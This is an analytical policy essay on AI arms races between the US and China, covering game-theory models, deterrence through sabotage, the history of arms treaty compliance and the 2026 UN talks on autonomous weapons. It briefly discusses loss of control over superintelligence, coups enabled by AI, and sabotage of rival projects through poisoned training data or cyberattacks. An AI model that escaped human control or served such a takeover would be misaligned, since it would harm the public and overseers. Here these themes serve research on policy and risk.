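Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A small cut in safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more dangerous. With n teams, these effects balance when safety equals μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier.

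What the teams know also matters. At full enmity and with μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leading team that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety for a better chance of winning. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its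 own, because a weak team is then less likely to win. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that know no one's capability, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

If regulation stopped most private AGI projects and left two military ones, the smaller number of teams could make the race safer. But rival armed forces may well feel more enmity than rival companies, which would raise the risk again. The model can't be used to determine whether a ban would hold, because every team in it has to race.

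The model by Armstrong and colleagues also gives only limited reason to worry about inspections. The danger in the model arises when teams that are already racing learn how close their rivals are, whereas an inspector could confirm that a state is keeping a ban without revealing how good its engineers are. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, sees more danger in ignorance. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate in a long, murky period before AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. She has conflict between states in mind, while Armstrong and colleagues model accidents, so openness could reduce the risk of conflict and increase the risk of accidents.

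### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-developed case for treating the race as an assurance game. It concerns superintelligence, which might follow soon after AGI. Advocates of an American race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what is at stake. The paper accepts these assumptions and argues that they make a race self-defeating, for three reasons.

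One danger of racing is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The racing state would be safe from attack if its rivals hadn't grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. A rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Spying poses a similar problem, because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, and stopping the theft gives it more reason to attack.

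Both states might also rather stop because they could lose control of the AI they build. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it. It would give that state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew faster than other states could match, and such rapid growth would leave its developers the least time to learn how to control it.

The last reason is that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would gain the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States, especially if officials ran it quickly and in secret.

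Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint even to building alone. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a lone builder gets 2, the state left behind gets 0, and two racing states get 1 each. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even poor verification could be enough. But the payoffs assume, without showing, that the danger is extreme, and like the 3s and 4s above, they are not measurements.

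The paper also describes a case in which a rational state would build. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build, and a 20% chance that China will build if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, building looks safer. A government can thus take the danger seriously and still race because it thinks its rival is more likely to build than its own engineers are to lose control.

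*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how bad their leaders must think a catastrophe would be for them to pause. A win by a racing state brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing brings none. If the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause holds when leaders think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A state should pause even against a racing rival only if that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between these thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, in which each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers both thresholds. When the states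 are unequal, the state that is ahead may pause while the other races, because the state that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners.

A "pause" in this model is weaker than a moratorium and looks more like slow, careful development, since a state that pauses can still win. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government institutes for AI safety. These show concern among scientists, voters and some officials, but reveal little about the people who would decide on a military AGI project. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

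The main objection to "The Manhattan Trap" is that leaders may believe in the prize but doubt the danger. If they put p, the probability of disaster, close to zero, they still face the original prisoner's dilemma. One such government is enough to start a race. If Chinese leaders put p at 1/2 and American leaders put it at 1/20, the United States will build regardless of what China does, and China's best response is to build too. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore holds only if both governments fear disaster and each knows that the other does.

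Some advocates of racing accept the danger but expect a lead to reduce it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this would happen, because China would have to tolerate the American project until it succeeded, and the United States would have to give up some of its lead for safety once it was winning. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its builders intended.

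### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since China could see the site by satellite and attack it. They expect states to deter each other instead by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

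States would escalate in steps, beginning by spying on a rival's developers. They could then secretly sabotage training, using insiders (some of them extorted) to tamper with the training data, or hackers to make chips fail more often. If this failed, they might openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres, and after that bomb the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. They also think a state could hardly protect its project, because above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

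In the two-state game, sabotage would work much like detection, by taking the prize away from a lone builder. Deterrence by threat of sabotage does not require militaries to obey any law, and a state could use it against a company's project or an army's. But the rival has to notice the project, be willing to attack it, and succeed. If the chances of these three steps were 70%, 60% and 70% (again only for illustration), the overall chance of successful sabotage would be about 29%, too low to deter building in the original game.

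The AI Frontiers commentary on MAIM objected that states may find it hard to judge how far a rival has got. They might miss a dangerous project or attack a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to tell the two apart, perhaps with AI inspectors of the kind Shulman proposed. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. MAIM would then need some of the same verification and mutual restraint that they think a moratorium would fail without. They answer that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections.

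The other main objection is that sabotage could lead to war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. If neither would, the threat to bomb data centres isn't credible. But they point out that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to stop a shift in the balance of power. They think a similar gamble would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. So the threat might fail early on, when acting on it would be least dangerous, and become credible only in a crisis.

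Secret sabotage avoids some of this danger but creates others. Mueller notes that states could carry out many attacks on AGI projects covertly, and that a victim can't deter attackers it can't identify. A state might also blame a rival for a training run that failed because of a software fault, and retaliate. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities. They see deterrence as a way to postpone superintelligence while states work out better verification, and don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

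### What Washington and Beijing say they want

American leaders talk openly about a race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration cites foreign competition as a reason not to regulate. But it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with an all-out race.

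China's government also wants to lead in AI, but it describes the aim differently. In 2017 it planned to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors", and they add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Some Chinese companies do have such ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

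Public statements are weak evidence about secret military plans, since a government with a covert project is unlikely to announce it, but they may still influence what a rival does. In an assurance game, a state builds if it expects its rival to build, and American talk of winning gives Chinese leaders a reason to expect the United States to build. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might therefore feel compelled to race even if it isn't racing now. They propose that the two countries start with joint research on AI safety. Neither would have to stop building AI to take part, and the research would make whoever reached superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

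## How states have kept and broken arms treaties

Governments' record under other arms treaties is a better guide to how they would behave under a treaty on military AI than their public statements are. A state that dislikes a limit on its armed forces can refuse to join the treaty, leave through the treaty's exit clause, break the limit openly, or stay in and cheat in secret. Other states can see the first three and respond by arming themselves or imposing sanctions. Only secret cheating depends on nobody noticing. Sceptics tend to overlook this difference and count all four as proof that treaties fail.

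States often refuse to join arms treaties. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. India, Pakistan and (though it has never confirmed this) Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, four members of the United Nations were outside the Chemical Weapons Convention at the end of 2023: Israel, which had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. These refusals are some evidence that treaties constrain their members, because states that could break them without consequences would have little reason to stay out.

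### Limits that lapsed when threats grew

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their largest warships. They capped battleships at 35,000 tons each, scrapped dozens of ships and mostly stopped building battleships for ten years. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their permitted weight, but Japan's lawful withdrawal did more to end the system. Japan had accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. In 1937 it began to build the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit.

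Five countries bordering Russia have left the treaty banning landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025, citing the Russian threat, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not withdraw this way because the treaty does not let a country leave during a war. It instead declared its obligations suspended. The treaty does not provide for suspension, so this was closer to an open breach. About 160 states remain members.

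These states kept the limits while they felt fairly safe and left when they no longer did, though their rivals had warning. The landmine ban requires six months' notice to withdraw, and the NPT requires three. If Shulman and Armstrong are right that a few months' lead in AGI could be decisive, three months' notice would be far too short for an AI treaty.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

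The worst known case of secret cheating involved the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspectors. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts how the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated the final text and deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. States signed the Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. But at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928.

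*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's and expected the leadership to pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, faced officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the defence ministry. On this account, the Soviet Union broke the treaty partly because a scientist wanted money for his field and a general wanted a bigger programme. Models that treat a state as a single player leave out such motives, which could also drive a military AI project.

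The programme grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if war with the United States seemed near. Scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director, put the staff at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Biological Weapons* gives a peak of 25,000 to 32,000.

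Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The Soviet Union also had real civilian biotechnology, which made the cover more plausible. Zilinskas explains that officials classified the biological programme even more strictly than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal, and very few generals knew of it. Researchers who interviewed senior Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993 produced two volumes that do not mention biology.

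The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Leitenberg describes how the FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme, stopping only in mid-1971. He concludes from interviews with former officials that the false reports did not affect the Soviet decision. Zilinskas does count distrust of Nixon's announcement among the causes, although he thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured a former American weapons laboratory and complained that the visit was superficial. Proper inspections might have made it harder for Smirnov to argue that the Americans were cheating.

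Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme long before they had proof. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main laboratories, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. When the two governments protested in the spring of 1990, Alibek delivered the official denial to a deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov. A University of Maryland (2019) presentation quotes Karpov's reply: "I know that none of what is written here is true."

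Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the Soviet biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew of the programme, but he kept denying it. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted it existed and promised to end it, but he kept the same military officials in their posts. That September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, then obstructed talks on arranging the visits until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid helped convert the Biopreparat sites to civilian work, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

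This case supports the sceptics on both motive and detection. The Soviet Union signed a ban, employed tens of thousands of people in breaking it, and kept the details hidden for 14 years after the treaty took effect. But the cheating brought it little advantage. According to Leitenberg, its delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska.

### Treaties with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW says it has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. More than half belonged to Russia, which had also inherited the secret biological programme. Russia and the United States both missed the treaty's final deadline, and the United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023 (OPCW,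 2024), eleven years late. These were open breaches, but inspectors could see that both countries were still destroying their weapons.

The inspectors were less successful with weapons that states did not declare. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using Novichok, a nerve agent absent from its declarations, to poison a former spy in Salisbury. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American airstrikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed about 1,400 people. The last of its declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and by January 2016 inspectors had verified the destruction of all its declared weapons in the two most important categories, according to the OPCW (2023). But Syrian forces kept using poison gas. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that other members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021,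 a largely symbolic penalty.

After President Bashar al-Assad fell, the new government let inspectors look further, and they found a significant cache of undeclared weapons and documents (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026, citing the new government's "concrete steps" to cooperate (AFP, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria*, 2026). Inspectors can check a declaration thoroughly and still miss what a government leaves out of it. But the treaty did remove a large declared arsenal during a civil war, so Assad had far less gas to use.

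The NPT, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, because American security guarantees and threats to withdraw aid also discouraged allies from building bombs. Still, almost every country has accepted the limit, and most have kept to it. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

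Iraq shows how a treaty member could cheat under inspection. It let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into the sites it declared while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors visited regularly. They learned of the secret work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger inspection agreement, which states can choose to accept.

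North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, then left in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other states had more than a decade of warning but found no acceptable way to stop it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which was still a member of the treaty. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the treaty as already under stress, with the Chinese and North Korean arsenals both growing.

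### What makes arms control succeed

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that whether states keep a limit on weapons depends on how desirable and how feasible the limit is. To judge desirability, leaders weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate harm and the danger of upsetting the balance between states. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states keep nuclear weapons because they are much more useful. Arms control therefore works best for weapons that are not especially valuable.

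To be feasible, an arms agreement needs a clear rule, states that are able to keep it, a way to verify that they do, and few enough parties whose agreement is essential. Before the First World War, for example, states had banned gas only in projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from cylinders at Ypres without technically breaking the rule. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, which set off reprisals that ended British and German restraint in bombing cities. Lamberth and Scharre also stress reciprocity, since states usually hold back because they fear that others will respond in kind. They think it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding.

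They list biological weapons among the successful bans, but the Soviet Union secretly built these weapons in huge quantities, even though the ban was clear and many officers doubted that they were useful. Calling the ban successful makes more sense if success means that few states have built such weapons and hardly any have used them. This would be a poor standard for AGI, because building the system may be the dangerous step.

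Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but think states might limit particular uses. As an example of a narrow limit, they suggest a ban on all small armed drones, including those without AI, because other states could not easily tell which drones had it. Applied to those drones and to AGI, their factors give roughly these results:

| Factor | Small armed drones | AGI |
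|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, and armies already rely on them | Possibly decisive, but unproven |
| Horror or danger | High if they hunt people without supervision | Extreme to leaders who fear losing control, slight to others |
| Clarity of the rule | Good if it covers all such drones | Poor for "AGI", good for a cap on training compute |
| Ability to comply | Fair, since soldiers can arm cheap civilian drones | Good, if the government controls its companies |
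| Ability to verify | Poor for software, better for hardware | Poor for abilities, perhaps better for chips |
| Countries needed | Dozens | A few, for now |

AGI's military value would make it harder to limit, just as military value has made states keep their nuclear weapons. But fewer countries would have to agree to a limit, because few can afford the largest training runs. Lamberth and Scharre also note that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their forces depend on it. For that reason, AGI, which no army has yet, may be easier to limit than drones.

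The case for a compute cap weakens as training becomes more efficient. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If AGI followed the same trend, a system that needed 16 times the permitted compute would fit under the cap three years later. States would have to keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky proposed, either by renegotiating each time or by agreeing on a schedule in advance.

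Dumbacher (2025) is more pessimistic. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, she classes AGI with information technologies such as computer networks and automation, which have no direct physical effect as weapons. States have never agreed on binding arms limits for these technologies, partly because their harms seem intangible and their uses are varied. She therefore expects norms and voluntary measures for AGI. Her comparison fits limits on how armies use AI better than limits on training, because training currently requires large numbers of chips that states can count, while a military that only ran a finished model would need far fewer.

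### What studies of treaties have found

Case studies leave room for picking convenient examples. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to avoid this by collecting every quantitative study of treaties' effects. They found 224 and could combine the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction.

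For treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement seemed to help. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, defined enforcement in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to be more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

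The review provides less evidence about arms control than its title suggests. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow and would exclude one between Washington and Beijing. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance lack rigorous studies, so the lack of a measured effect does not show that those treaties failed. The NPT's effect would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without it.

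The finding about oversight also combines very different treaties. A government that mistreats its own citizens in breach of a human rights treaty does not usually threaten the other members, so they have little reason to act on what monitors find, whereas a breach of an arms treaty can endanger them. The review's result on enforcement does fit the arms cases. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false accounts, and the OPCW exposed Syria's use of gas, but other states did not impose penalties strong enough to stop the violations in either case.

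### Whether China would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue against any AI treaty with China, citing as precedents Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with arms control. They contend that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty in the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They also argue that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so a treaty that slowed everyone else would help it catch up.

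Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document and a phishing campaign. According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep advanced chips and chip-making tools from its adversaries without seeking their agreement. They admit that smugglers and foreign cloud customers evade the existing controls. But if the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it might also be able to use that tracking to verify a treaty. Inspectors would not need to know what a model was writing if the treaty limited only the compute used to train it.

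Versailles is a weak precedent for secret cheating. The victors imposed its terms on Germany, which had much reason to resent them. Germany did cheat in secret during the 1920s. Zilinskas mentions that German units trained at a Soviet test site with chemical weapons, which the treaty forbade Germany to have. But better inspections would have made little difference, because other governments, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves write, knew of the German violations and lacked the will to act. When Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription in March 1935, the treaty's defenders only protested.

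The Soviet record is mixed. The Soviet Union broke the treaty banning biological weapons from the start, while the United States kept it. This would have been Dodge and Hochberg's best example, but they don't mention it. The United States gave up little by signing, since Nixon had already renounced such weapons. Yet in 1987, while Gorbachev's government was hiding its biological programme, it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and admitted American inspectors. It then destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States. The biological treaty had no inspectors. The missile treaty also removed American missiles that Moscow feared, so inspection was not the only difference between the two. Still, the same leadership kept one treaty while breaking the other, which makes it hard to argue that the Soviet Union cheated whatever the terms.

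In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and took the radar down. Decades later, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty, and left that treaty in 2019 after Russia denied the accusation. The United States had already withdrawn lawfully from the missile-defence treaty in 2002, because it wanted defences that the treaty forbade. American law may make it harder for the government to cheat secretly, but it doesn't stop the country from leaving a treaty that no longer serves its interests. Because the United States could leave an AI treaty once it discovered a Chinese breach, its risk would be limited to the time before the discovery.

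Dodge and Hochberg support their claim about Chinese intentions mainly with China's conduct in trade. China has little record of complying with or breaking limits on major weapons, because it has never accepted a cap on its nuclear arsenal. That suggests it might refuse a strict AI treaty rather than sign and break one, which would at least leave the United States free to continue. Their point about catching up is stronger, because in the model of Roussel and colleagues, too, the state that is behind has more to gain from racing while its rival pauses.

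### When a single breach could decide the outcome

Defenders of arms control argue that a treaty can be useful even if some states break it. Lamberth and Scharre write that partly successful agreements can still make relations between states more stable and reduce suffering. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, makes the same argument about AI regulation in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, saying that merely making a catastrophe less likely would be a win. He thinks a treaty needs a common interest and a way to verify compliance, and that verification is harder because software is easy to change and hide.

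The benefit of a chemical weapons treaty grows roughly with compliance, since armies can do far less harm once nine-tenths of the world's gas is gone. AGI may be different, because one successful project could be enough for a catastrophe or for one state's dominance. Suppose five states could build AGI, and each independently has a 10% chance of cheating successfully. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If only two states could build it, the chance would be 19%. Both figures are far below near-certainty, but well above the 10% that 90% compliance might suggest.

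The value of this reduction depends on which danger is greater. If the main danger is that builders lose control of AGI, every project a treaty prevents makes everyone safer, including the states that cheat. If the main danger is that a hostile state gets AGI first, a state that keeps the treaty may raise its rival's chance of winning. Dodge and Hochberg worry about a rival getting AGI first, while Bengio worries more about losing control, so they could agree on how often states would cheat and still disagree about the treaty.

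Even a treaty that some states break can slow those states down, because a covert project has to stay small or move slowly to avoid attention and cannot recruit openly. But other states must use the delay to find the project, which took more than a decade in the Soviet and Syrian cases. None of the secret programmes described here gave the state that cheated a decisive advantage before others discovered it. If AGI could give its builder such an advantage within months, other states would have to detect a breach far faster than they did in these cases.

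## What states have agreed about military AI

Since 2023, groups of states have agreed on several texts about military AI, but none of them legally binds an army. The longest-running talks concern autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 states decided to continue them for two more years.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add a protocol to it for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, such as mines or incendiary weapons, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons can cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used such lasers. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*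 (2026).

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft the "elements" of an agreement, and the group finished in September 2026. Its report says armies should use autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the targets, area and duration of each operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. A weapon falls outside the report's description of autonomous weapons if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and timing.

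Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States had insisted on cuts. The final version of the text no longer refers to design and development, to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. So even for weapons, the two governments would not accept language about what armies build, as opposed to how they use it.

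States had proposed two rival plans by the time the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

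The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single state can stop a proposal. After an all-night session, they agreed on a compromise early on 21 November. The experts will meet for ten days a year and draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to 日本時事新聞's account of the final document. In 2028 they will report to the parties and recommend whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

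Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The agreement goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, since the experts will now write the instrument itself. But they too must work by consensus, so the states that opposed a treaty this time can do so again in 2028.

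### Who blocked a treaty

News reports disagree about who prevented treaty negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and so does ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). ABC Color also reports that states agreed to open "formal negotiations", but the final document does not contain the word "negotiate".

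That document records that the parties failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure, but it does not name the objectors. According to other UN records, the United States argued for a non-binding text in a working paper dated 4 November, and all three countries had voted against negotiations in New York three weeks before the conference.

Russia did the most to obstruct the conference itself. Diplomats told The News International that Russia's objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled (*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Russia was trying to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. A year earlier, a dispute about observers had led Australia (2025) to submit a protest on behalf of almost 50 other states. Some of the delay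 therefore had little to do with AI. Even if Russia had given way, American opposition alone would have prevented a treaty mandate.

### The vote in New York

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

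The opposition had changed since 2023, when the committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 to 5. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and Israel and North Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States opposed the later call to negotiate but had not opposed the 2023 resolution, which requested only governments' views and a report.

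Support for a treaty is also weaker than the 163 votes suggest, because the resolution calls for an "instrument", which need not be binding. By September, 76 states had backed talks on binding rules, and more than 95 did so during the Geneva conference, by the count of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Few of the strongest military powers are leading this effort. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a draft of the previous year's resolution, lists 21 sponsors, none of which has nuclear weapons. China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described this to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity.

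Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. But the United States, Russia and China could stay out of the treaty, as they did with the landmine ban, which also came from outside the CCW. Their absence would leave most of the world's leading military AI unregulated, though the treaty might still make such weapons less acceptable.

### Whether existing law is enough

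The opponents mainly argue that international humanitarian law, the law of war, already covers autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. In its working paper, the United States said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It added that states could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and tactics changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them well.

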